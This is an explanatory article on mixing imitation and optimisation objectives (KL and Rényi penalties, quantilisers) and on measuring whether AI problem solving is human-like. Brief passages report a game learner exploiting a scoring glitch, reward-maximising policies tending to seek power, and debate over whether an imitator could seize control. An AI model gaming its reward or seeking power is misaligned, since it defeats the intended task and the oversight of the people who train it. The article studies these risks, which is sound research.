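# Combining imitation and optimisation objectives to obtain human-like problem solving

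## Imitation, optimisation and the objective that mixes them

A machine-learning system can learn a task by imitation, training on records of what people did so that it does the same, or by optimisation, trying out actions while training favours whatever raises a number that stands for success. Researchers have combined the two in game-playing programs and in language models (the software behind chatbots). In these systems, training rewards scoring well and penalises behaviour that a human probably would not show. Whether this produces a machine that solves problems as a person would depends a good deal on the penalty, which compares the system with a model of human behaviour that may be poor.

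### Copying people

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation. An engineer collects pairs of situations and human actions, trains a model to predict the action from the situation, and has the system carry out whatever the model predicts. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), gives the example of a driver who was recorded turning right at a crossroads. The learner has to reproduce that choice. Over a dataset, cloning means choosing the model that gives the recorded human actions the highest average log probability. The method is used more widely than the term. In *How common is imitation?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out that translation systems copy human translators and object-recognition systems copy human labellers.

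Models trained only to imitate people often play worse than those people. The chess engine Maia is a set of models, each trained on roughly 10 million games from the Lichess server to predict the moves of players in one rating band. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model of players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of rating points short of them, except in very fast games that leave little time for planning. Go programs built by pure imitation had also stayed at mid-expert level, even though they learned from top experts and masters. Jacob and colleagues find it plausible that stronger players plan more deeply, which would explain why a model that predicts moves without looking ahead plays worse than they do. The weakest Maia models, however, seem to beat the players they copy, because predicting the most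 likely move averages away each player's own blunders.

Cloning can still be the stronger method for some tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the competing score-driven methods could not.

A copy can also drift away from the situations in its training data, which are the ones people got themselves into. Once it makes a mistake, it may face a situation that no person in the data met. If a robot hand closes slightly off-centre on a cup, for example, the cup tilts and further mistakes become more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. If the copy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, a task of T steps gives it T chances to make a first error. Each first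 error can lead to mistakes on up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With one error per thousand steps and a task of a hundred steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if every error stayed isolated.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to run the partly trained copy, ask the expert what to do in the situations the copy reached, add those answers to the data and train again. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

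Fifteen years of later work have produced more varied results. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that theorists have found settings in which the guarantee does not worsen with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors grow at most quadratically when actions are discrete, as in a board game, but describes exponential growth in continuous control, as with a robot arm. The finding most relevant to human-like problem solving comes from *To Distill or Decide?* (2025). Its experiments showed strong drift when the learner could not represent the expert's behaviour, while earlier experiments with a capable enough learner had shown little. This suggests that the underlying cause is a mismatch between the learner's and the expert's abilities rather than a shortage of examples, in which case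 more recordings of people will not fix the drift.

### Chasing a score

Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. The system acts and receives a score, usually called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. A program learning a video game this way might press buttons at random at first, then gradually favour the actions that earn points. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself (self-play) and became stronger than any human.

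Optimising a score causes problems when the score doesn't match the intended task. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a game-playing learner that finds a glitch worth a great many points. It will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they find more loopholes.

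Even a score that correctly measures success doesn't determine how an agent achieves it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, report that score-driven agents often shake and spin while completing their tasks. They trained simulated robot hands to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball, and people who watched could easily pick out the ordinary reinforcement learners as non-human. Jacob and colleagues note that people still find AlphaZero's moves hard to follow, even when they can query its analysis interactively.

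### One objective for both

Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, put the two aims into one formula:

v(P) = E_P[s] − γ·D(P‖Q)

Here P is the trained policy, the system's distribution over actions after training. Q is the imitation policy, a model trained to predict what a human would do, also called the anchor, base or reference policy. The score of an action is s, and E_P[s] is the average score of actions drawn from P. D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q match and grows as they diverge. The penalty weight γ sets how much v falls for each unit of D(P‖Q), so a larger γ leads to closer imitation. The aim of training is to find the P with the highest v.

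The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose a person uses the standard method 90% of the time and a shortcut 10% of the time, and Q has learned these frequencies exactly. A policy P that uses each method half the time has a divergence from Q of 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51. The order of P and Q affects the result, since swapping them gives 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37.

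Behavioural cloning orders the distributions in the KL divergence the opposite way from the mixed objective. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) explains that maximising the log probability of the expert's actions is the same as minimising the KL divergence with the expert first and the learner second. This order penalises the learner for leaving out things the expert does. Putting P first, as the mixed objective does, penalises the learner for actions that are unlikely under Q.

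Now let the shortcut score 1 and the standard method 0.

| Share of shortcuts under P | Average score | D(P‖Q) | v at γ = 1 | v at γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (pure copy) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 0.23 | 0.07 | **0.16** | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| 86% | 0.86 | 1.59 | −0.73 | **0.46** |
| 100% (pure optimiser) | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.42 |

The best policy takes the shortcut 23% of the time at γ = 1 and 86% of the time at γ = 0.25. Both figures follow from the general solution with a KL penalty, in which the best P(x) is Q(x) multiplied by e^(s(x)/γ) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. An action with zero probability under Q therefore stays at zero however well it scores, but one that is only rare under Q can become the usual choice.

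Comparing papers requires checking which term the weight multiplies, because the same trade-off can be written either way. *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (2025) minimises the KL divergence minus λ times the reward, so a large λ means less imitation.

Taylor's short post of 6 April 2016 is mostly about the choice of D. It considers Rényi divergence, a family that runs from KL to a penalty whose best policy is a quantiliser (an agent that samples from the better-scoring part of Q). Taylor credits the idea that Q should estimate what a human would do to "Patrick", probably Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with Taylor that year. The post also raises a doubt about this idea. If a system can solve a Sudoku but cannot solve it the way a human does, its Q will be a bad copy of a human solver, and staying near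 Q is little evidence that the system solves the puzzle as a human would.

Christiano worked on the same difficulty in a series of posts from around that time. He thought the main problem with imitation was that copying a person is often harder than reaching the goal by other means. *Against mimicry* uses a block-stacking robot to show that the closest available imitation of a person may copy only the person's failures. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he tries to combine the advantages of imitation and maximisation, and proposes that the human do the task in a way the system can copy. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the aim for a video game as playing as well as possible without doing anything a human wouldn't.

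### Where the mixing happens

The most direct way to mix the two objectives is during training. Developers of language models first train a model on text and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning under a limit on its KL divergence from the earlier model, an approach that *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes as appealing and popular. Guo and colleagues used a different method from a KL penalty. They cut human demonstrations into short sequences of movements, compressed these into a fixed set, and used reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose from it. The agent could pursue the score freely, but only with human-style movements, and people struggled to tell it from a human.

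The two objectives can also be combined at decision time. A chess program can search possible continuations while favouring moves to which the imitation policy assigns high probability, with a single parameter controlling how strongly. Jacob and colleagues did this with the existing Maia models without retraining them. For the board game Diplomacy, they wrote the objective explicitly as expected reward minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the imitation policy.

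The choice of data is the least visible place where optimisation can enter. Training Q on games between strong players moves it towards higher scores before any formula is applied. Some methods that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review also weight each demonstrator by how reliable the demonstrations seem. Data selection has limits, though. Each Maia model trained on a stronger band improved by much less than the players did. The choice of data also determines whose behaviour will count as human when a penalty is added later, and developers can easily make that decision without noticing.

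### Why want a human-like solution

Some of the reasons are practical. People have to predict what a machine will do, and they do so by assuming it follows familiar conventions. Jacob and colleagues observe that a self-driving car at a four-way stop needs to follow drivers' existing customs, and that a different rule it had learned with copies of itself would be no use, however efficient. People also want to learn from strong programs and check their work, which is hard when the programs' reasoning is unlike their own. Demonstrations also carry knowledge that nobody knows how to put into a score, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup (an example from *Physical AI*).

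Imitation is also meant to make systems safer. *Against mimicry* notes that a perfect imitator "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. But Christiano, who wrote it, concluded that this guarantee fails for real systems because they cannot imitate perfectly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* makes a more modest case for penalising departures from a familiar policy. Policies that maximise reward tend to seek power, so staying close to a familiar policy is a reasonable way to try to avoid disastrous ones, at some loss of performance.

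Not all of these reasons require the same kind of human-likeness. The car at the junction only has to behave like a human driver, however it chooses its actions. For someone who wants to check a proof or learn a chess plan, the steps need to be human-like as well.

### Whether human-like means safe

Human-like thinking is an ability that people use for all sorts of ends. A psychopath, for example, reasons in a recognisably human way. Taylor and colleagues considered "do what a trusted human would have done" a plausible goal for an advanced system, but this depends heavily on the human being trusted, because the same paper describes people as often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". Participants in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* added that even decent people may act badly in extreme or unfamiliar circumstances, and that copies of them would too.

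Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that similarity to people still rules out a great deal of behaviour. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and a highly advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

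Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that accurate prediction needs an internal component that directs attention towards a goal, and that this component would do best by seizing control of the world. They reply that the component's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation it serves. The simplest account it could form of its own effects would therefore cover only that computation, and would give it no reason to seek influence outside it.

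The argument is persuasive for a finished, accurate imitator, but less so for one still in training. A critic in *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that a neural network might learn to plan before it learns to plan "like a human, warts and all", and would be dangerous in the interval. Another participant thought that imitation accurate enough to be safe is a narrower target than human-level ability, and so likely to arrive later.

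Cohen and Hutter's argument is also harder to apply to the mixed objective, because it depends on all the optimisation pressure going towards being indistinguishable from humans, and a score adds a second target. In the example above, the human took the shortcut 10% of the time, while the best policy at γ = 0.25 takes it 86% of the time, so an observer could quickly tell them apart.

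## Deciding what counts as human-like and how to measure it

An observer who counts shortcuts would notice the policy that takes them 86% of the time, but would miss one that takes them as often as people do but on different problems, or one that makes each choice through a calculation no person could carry out. A designer therefore has to decide whether to match people's results, their actions along the way, or the method that produced those actions.

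### Results, actions and methods

Sudoku shows how much these targets can differ. The solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has one solution, so all successful solvers end with the same grid, which does not show how they found it. The order in which a solver writes in the digits is a record of actions, and the method is the reasoning behind each digit.

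Cognitive scientists have long distinguished weak equivalence, where two programs give the same output for the same input, from strong equivalence, where they also use the same procedure (Pylyshyn, 1984, *Constraining Functional Architecture*). Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, makes strong equivalence exact by requiring that every intermediate state of one procedure have exactly one counterpart in the other, and that each step lead to the corresponding state.

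Buller discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. Its program might compute (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, or it might compute the same product and add 2n − n. The two programs give the same output for every input but pass through different states. Any computable task has indefinitely many programs like these, so no amount of input and output data can determine which one a machine is running.

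Matching people's results and matching their actions are both forms of weak equivalence, and differ only in how much behaviour counts as output. Matching their method requires strong equivalence. Pylyshyn thought we could still find evidence for or against it, because some behaviour, such as how long a person takes and what they say while working, gives information about the process as well as being a product of it.

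He also rejected matching that evidence by having a program calculate a human response time and print it beside the answer. This would not explain the time, which should depend on the work the program does to get the answer. Similarly, once developers train a system to reproduce a measure, a good score on that measure is much weaker evidence about the system's method.

The training data limit which aspects of human problem solving a system can learn to match. A system trained on final answers can learn to get the same results as people, and one trained on logs of situations and actions, such as game records, can learn to act the same way. Matching the method requires, at a minimum, records of the work in between, such as spoken reasoning, timings or eye movements. Pylyshyn warns that people who think aloud leave out steps and sometimes invent reasons afterwards, and that the technique only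 suits slow, deliberate tasks. A system can also learn to produce human-sounding reasoning without using the method it describes.

### Matching people's choices

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model's most likely action is the one the human took. Chess researchers use it often because game records make it easy to compute. A high score shows that the model predicts the usual choice, but little else. In the earlier example, a person uses the standard method 90% of the time. Any model that ranks that method first scores 90%, whether it gives the method a probability of 60% or 100%.

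The likelihood of people's choices is a better measure because it uses the model's whole distribution. It is usually reported as the average negative log probability that the model assigned to what people did, so lower is better. A perfect model of this person scores 0.33 because the person is unpredictable. A model that splits its probability 60/40 scores 0.55, and one that gives the shortcut zero probability scores infinity. With real data nobody knows the minimum achievable score, so a likelihood score is hard to interpret without scores from other models.

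The divergence penalty can't replace this test, since the imitation policy may itself be a poor copy.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, used likelihood to measure how well a model predicts human choices across 160 psychology experiments. They turned the experiments into text, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the human responses. For the main test they held out 10% of the participants. On these people, the fine-tuned model, Centaur, had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It did better than the specialised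 models in all but one experiment.

Centaur made these predictions using each person's real earlier choices. Acting without them is harder, because an imitating model can drift away from human behaviour. Binz and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which Centaur saw only its own earlier choices. In a task with two options of uncertain value, it earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar option to a similar degree. In a task that separates learning by habit from learning by planning, its runs included both styles and mixtures of them, as the human data did, whereas a model of the average participant would have missed that variety.

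*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that such predictive success is a sign of shared mechanisms, and argues that judging a fine-tuned model requires examining its training data carefully. The first objection would hold however good the predictions became, for the reason Buller's two programs illustrate. Centaur's results are still good evidence about actions, which may be enough for a designer who only needs a simulated participant or a predictable partner.

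Errors can be more informative than correct answers, since a problem with one right answer usually has many wrong ones. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* compares people and models on 150 problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony doubles in size every day and reaches its final size after 60 days, and the solver must say when it was half that size. The correct answer is 59 days, but many people halve the 60 and answer 30. Most answers from small early models were wrong in other ways, and some showed that the model had misunderstood the question. Later models made the same mistake as people, but ChatGPT, which came after them, did not.

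A similar comparison uses the Wason task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that people and several models did better when the rule was realistic. Two of the larger models also beat chance when the rule was arbitrary, but people did not, even those who took longer to answer.

A model could pick up these mistakes from text written by people who made them, without sharing whatever causes them in people. Mistakes also create a conflict within the mixed objective, because a higher score usually means fewer mistakes. A designer who wants a strong solver that uses human methods has to decide which mistakes are part of the method and which ones training should remove.

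### Time and effort

Timing can rule out some methods even when all of them would give the same answers. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. People took longer with longer lists, so they were searching through the list in memory. The digit's position in the list made no difference to the time, which suggests that they went through the whole list even after finding the digit.

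Pylyshyn's general version is complexity equivalence. Two procedures have it if their use of time, memory or other resources varies in the same way with the properties of the problem. Total time doesn't matter, since it depends on the machine. He considers complexity equivalence necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence, and applying it to people also requires assuming that response time tracks the number of mental steps. He would accept that assumption where results from other methods keep agreeing with it. Buller sees a deeper problem, arguing that timing can favour one procedure over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state, and that research on human procedures therefore has to proceed together with research on the brain.

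Researchers usually measure a reasoning model's effort by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) found that this length predicts human response times. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for the model DeepSeek-R1 on seven reasoning tasks, the correlation averaged 0.57 between problems within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. Token counts therefore account for roughly a third of the variation in human times within a typical task. The correlation across tasks is higher, but it compares only seven tasks.

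Reading time could explain some of the match between human response times and model token counts, because people take longer to read longer questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) addresses this by statistically controlling for item length, which had a correlation of 0.669 with human response time. The correlation between human times and the token counts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, remained highly significant after this correction.

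Hu and Wang summarise several criticisms of the finding made in 2026. Vankov and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning-effort setting and saw almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long chains of thought for questions as easy as 2 + 2, and concluded that the length might be learned wordiness. Dujmović compared the case to a bird and a car, whose behaviour can correlate without any shared mechanism. Another critic questioned whether the chain-of-thought text reflects the model's computation at all. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were defending a similarity at the rational level, meaning how effort fits the demands of a problem, and not at the level of the algorithm, so they do not claim strong equivalence.

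Hu and Wang then ran their own test with two GPT-OSS models, three effort settings and six tasks. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting. They take this stability as a sign that training fixes how the models allocate effort. But the effort setting hardly changed the number of tokens in arithmetic, and Hu and Wang point out that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the manipulation had failed. The statistical tests were also inconclusive.

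The arithmetic comparisons are more convincing. The models generated more tokens for the harder version of a problem in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit slowed people reliably when the problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same pattern. Carrying adds work without making the question longer, so a tendency to write more for longer questions would not explain this result.

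Difficulty alone could explain a high correlation across tasks, since many different methods need more steps for harder problems. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reports that reasoning models spend more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get it right, and that people show the opposite pattern. Both take longer on hard problems, but they seem to respond differently when an attempt is going badly. This difference matters more than the correlation if the goal is a model that solves problems the way people do.

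Imitating a reasoning trace may not reproduce how effort varies either. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with models that learned to imitate its reasoning. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the imitators, a barely significant difference (p = 0.044). The result shows that a model can learn to write long reasoning without learning which problems take people longer. Because the imitators copied a machine, it does not show that imitating people would fail in the same way.

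In games and other tasks with many moves, a machine that moves differently from a person soon faces different situations, so a difference in thinking time may reflect the situations. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* addresses this by making the agent follow each person's recorded moves and measuring at every step how likely it was to simulate the future before acting. This approach would suit chess, because Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that players think longer in positions where further thought is more valuable.

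### Watching the solver work

Human judges can notice differences that nobody thought to measure. Guo and colleagues used them to compare robot hands, and developers of simulated drivers use automatic realism scores for a similar purpose. A system that fools the judges has matched people in the ways the judges could see and knew to look for. Pauses and occasional mistakes might be enough to make it seem human, and judges shown only a finished Sudoku would have to guess whether a person had solved it.

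A trace provides more information, but researchers first have to find out what people's traces look like. Lee, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2008), in *The psychological puzzle of Sudoku*, did this for beginners. They proposed that people first learn seven simple tactics, each of which deduces a digit from digits already in the grid. In an exclusion tactic, the solver rules out every digit but one for a cell. In an inclusion tactic, the solver looks for the only cell in a box that can hold a particular digit. Depending on the tactic, the solver has to consider between one and five rows, columns and boxes together.

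In the first experiment, ten students who had never tried Sudoku spent 15 minutes on each of three puzzles and wrote down a reason for every digit. They placed only about two correct digits per puzzle. Simple tactics accounted for 83% of their inferences, and they chose exclusion over inclusion 85% of the time. When they could either build on the digit they had just placed or make an unrelated inference, they built on it 87% of the time. They got 28% of their digits wrong, sometimes because they overlooked a digit already in the row, column or box.

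A second experiment gave 18 students up to four minutes to find one digit at a time:

| Tactic | Rows, columns and boxes to consider | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 2 | 83% | 47 s |
| Inclusion | 2 | 67% | 122 s |
| Inclusion | 3 | 64% | 159 s |
| Inclusion | 4 | 50% | 171 s |
| Inclusion | 5 | 58% | 165 s |

The rise in time across the inclusion tactics was statistically reliable, but the fall in accuracy was not. Accuracy improved slightly at five, probably because four copies of the same digit around a box are easy to spot. When students failed, they usually left the cell empty rather than guessing.

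Harder puzzles require solvers to change strategy by writing down the possible digits for each cell and gradually eliminating them. Lee and colleagues expect people to make this change when simple tactics stop working, but they had no data on when it happens. In a third experiment, 20 students worked on problems that required these advanced tactics. Those who received grids with the possible digits already filled in solved more problems and solved them faster.

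Lee and colleagues also wrote a program that solves Sudoku without any of the seven simple tactics. It removes each known digit from the possibilities for every cell in the same row, column and box, and repeats. A trace of this program would show eliminations all over the grid from the start. To match the beginners, a trace would have to show the program placing digits one at a time, mostly by exclusion, and usually following up the last digit placed. The program would also have to take longer over inclusion than exclusion, leave cells blank when stuck, and begin listing possibilities only on puzzles that need it. A trace that matched experienced players would look different, since they can finish an easy puzzle in about ten minutes.

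Comparing traces requires deciding what counts as a step. Pylyshyn discusses a warning from Newell and Simon, who studied people thinking aloud. Steps that are too large hide the real problem solving, and steps that are too small look arbitrary because they don't show the plan that explains them. For Sudoku, one tactic per step is a sensible size, while "complete this box" would hide most of the reasoning.

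Even a perfectly human-like sequence of steps may not show how a model reached its answers. The model might find a digit by mass elimination and then write the exclusion argument that a student would have given. The students' reasons are open to a milder version of this doubt, because they wrote them after filling in the digit.

### Altered problems and internal representations

One way to test a stated method is to change the problem. If a solver's stated reason for excluding a 7 is that there is already one in the same column, an experimenter can remove that 7 and see whether the solver still excludes it. Another test replaces the digits with nine letters, which leaves the logic intact, as Lee and colleagues note. Someone who relies on the tactics should still be able to use them, while a system that had memorised patterns of digits might fail. Passing shows that the method does not depend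 on the altered detail. It does not show that the method is human-like, because a machine with a general method of its own, such as the elimination program, would also pass.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on altered experiments. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a task that had two, and tried logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the fine-tuning data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three cases. With the third option, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a specialised psychological model (lower is better). These results make it unlikely that Centaur simply memorised the fine-tuning data. They are less conclusive about whether it drew on Llama's original training text, which could have included descriptions of similar experiments.

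Internal representations are the closest thing to direct evidence of how a model solves a problem. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people, each making 300 choices, better than Llama's did. Centaur's fine-tuning used no brain data, so this result is more than a fit to the training target. *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, compares a reasoning model and other agents with people on both gameplay and brain scans.

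Predicting brain activity from a system's activity shows that the system's activity contains related information, but not that the system uses this information as people do, or at all. A stronger test would alter the representation and check whether behaviour changes as the proposed human method implies. In Sudoku, for example, researchers could find where a model represents "there is a 7 in this column", erase that representation, and see whether the model starts to allow a second 7.

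### What to settle before training

Developers who choose their measures after seeing the results can nearly always find one on which the system looks human. They should write down the following before training starts:

- Which target the system has to meet: human results, human actions or a human method.
- Whose behaviour counts, including their level of skill, and which people's data will stay out of training for the final test.
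- The likelihood score to beat, with the imitation policy, the untrained base model and a pure optimiser as comparisons. Where possible, the same people should repeat some problems, to show how consistent they are with themselves.
- How the system will do when it acts on its own earlier choices, as well as when it predicts the next human one.
- Which human errors should remain, and which the score is meant to remove.
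- The unit of effort, the correction for problem length, and a comparison of right and wrong attempts at the same problem.
- The size of a step in a trace, and the order of steps that would count against a human method.
- A set of altered problems, with predictions of what a person using the method would do on each.
- At least one test of method that developers will use neither in the training objective nor to choose between versions of the system.

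## Choosing the penalty for departing from human behaviour

Training discourages only the kinds of departure from human behaviour that its penalty measures. Some penalties grow quickly when a policy takes actions that people almost never take, but hardly increase when it abandons the method people use most. Others do the opposite. The Rényi divergences that jessicata proposed have an adjustable order, α, which controls how much rare actions increase the penalty.

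### The Rényi family

The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α−1) · ln E_P[(P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)]

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times as often the trained policy takes action x as the imitation policy does. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit there is the KL divergence. At α = 2 the formula gives the log of the average ratio. Raising α gives more weight to the largest ratios, and at α = ∞ only the largest one counts, so the divergence is ln max P(x)/Q(x). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that D_α never decreases as α rises, so at a fixed penalty weight, raising α never lowers the penalty on a given policy.

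To see what the order does, split the shortcuts in the earlier example into two kinds. People use the standard method 90% of the time (score 0), an ordinary shortcut 9% of the time (score 0.5) and a rare trick 1% of the time (score 1). So Q = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and s = (0, 0.5, 1). With γ = 0.2, the best policies are as follows, with rounded figures:

| Penalty | Standard | Shortcut | Trick | Trick compared with Q | Average score |
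|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure copy) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1× | 0.06 |
| α = ½ | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 82× | 0.84 |
| α = 1 (KL) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 43× | 0.58 |
| α = 2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 24× | 0.62 |
| α = ∞ | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10× | 0.55 |

The rare trick dominates when the penalty's order is low. Raising the order limits the trick, but here it also eliminates the standard method, which people use nine times out of ten.

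### KL as Bayesian updating

The general KL solution from the first worked example is P*(x) = Q(x)·e^(s(x)/γ)/Z, where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, is short. Rewriting the objective in terms of P* gives

v(P) = γ·ln Z − γ·D(P‖P*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is the single best policy. In the example, multiplying Q by e^(s/γ) gives 0.90, 1.10 and 1.48. Dividing each by their total, 3.48, gives the KL row of the table.

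Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Q is the prior, e^(s/γ) is the evidence in favour of each action, and P* is the posterior. The prior odds of the trick against the standard method are 1 to 90. The evidence favours the trick by e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 148 to 90.

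The Bayesian reading also gives a way to sample from P* without training anything. A program draws an action from Q, keeps it with probability e^((s−1)/γ), where 1 is the top score, and otherwise draws again. It always keeps the trick, but keeps the shortcut 8% of the time and the standard method 0.7%. On average it needs about 43 draws for each action it keeps. Every action it keeps is something a person might have done, provided Q is a good model of people. Otherwise, the program favours high-scoring actions from a poor imitation of people.

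Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty would be useful even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model that maximises score alone ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text. The penalty preserves some of the model's original variety, which matters for a system meant to resemble people, since people vary too. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as the penalty weight.

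### Capping every action with a quantiliser

At α = ∞ the penalty depends only on the largest ratio, r. Once one action has reached that ratio, raising other actions to it does not increase the penalty. The best policy is therefore a quantiliser with q = 1/r, which gives the highest-scoring action r times its probability under Q, then does the same for each next-best action until no probability remains.

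The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's original paper on quantilisers, describes a quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser when the base distribution reflects what people would do. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact probabilities. Every action x above a threshold score gets Q(x)/q, the action at the threshold gets the remaining probability, and lower-scoring actions get zero. With q = 0.1, the trick gets 0.01/0.1 = 0.10 and the shortcut gets 0.09/0.1 = 0.90, which leaves nothing for the standard method. Setting q = 1 gives pure imitation. As q approaches zero, the agent takes the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under Q.

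A program can approximate a 0.1-quantiliser by drawing 1,000 actions from Q, ranking them by score and picking one at random from the best 100. Carey instead ranked the human demonstrations and trained a model to imitate only the top fraction.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler still, since the program draws n actions and takes the best one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergence of this method at every order. At α = ∞ the bound approaches ln n, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as under Q. Taking the best of 10 in the example gives (0.35, 0.56, 0.10). The trick is about as common as with the 0.1-quantiliser, but the standard method keeps some probability because sometimes all ten draws are the standard method.

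If γ is fixed instead of q, the scores determine the best q. When the scores vary smoothly and the top scores do not have too long a tail, the best q is the one at which the average score of the selected actions exceeds the lowest selected score by γ. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives q = 2γ. With only a few possible actions, the best q jumps as γ changes. In the example, pure copying is best when γ is above 0.215, the 0.1-quantiliser is best between 0.195 and 0.215, and always using the trick is best below 0.195. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting the setting that controls a quantiliser can seem to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly. In the example, a small decrease in γ takes the policy from copying people to never using their usual method.

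For tasks with many steps, the designer must also choose whether to cap each step or the whole solution. If an agent may make each step up to 10 times as likely, a particular sequence of 20 steps can become 10^20 times as likely as under Q. Capping the whole sequence at 10 times its likelihood under Q allows an average increase of only about 12% per step. This may partly explain why, as MIRI reports, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

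### Orders between and below these

For orders between 1 and ∞, jessicata says only that the best policy interpolates between the KL solution and a quantiliser. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows how:

P(x) ∝ Q(x) · max(0, s(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)), where t = E_P[s] − γα/(α−1)

Actions that score below the threshold t get zero probability. For actions above it, the ratio P/Q rises as a power of the score. At α = 2 the power is 1, so the ratio rises linearly. As α grows, the power shrinks towards zero, so every action above the threshold gets the same ratio, as in a quantiliser. As α falls towards 1, the threshold drops below every score and the ratio becomes the exponential of the KL solution.

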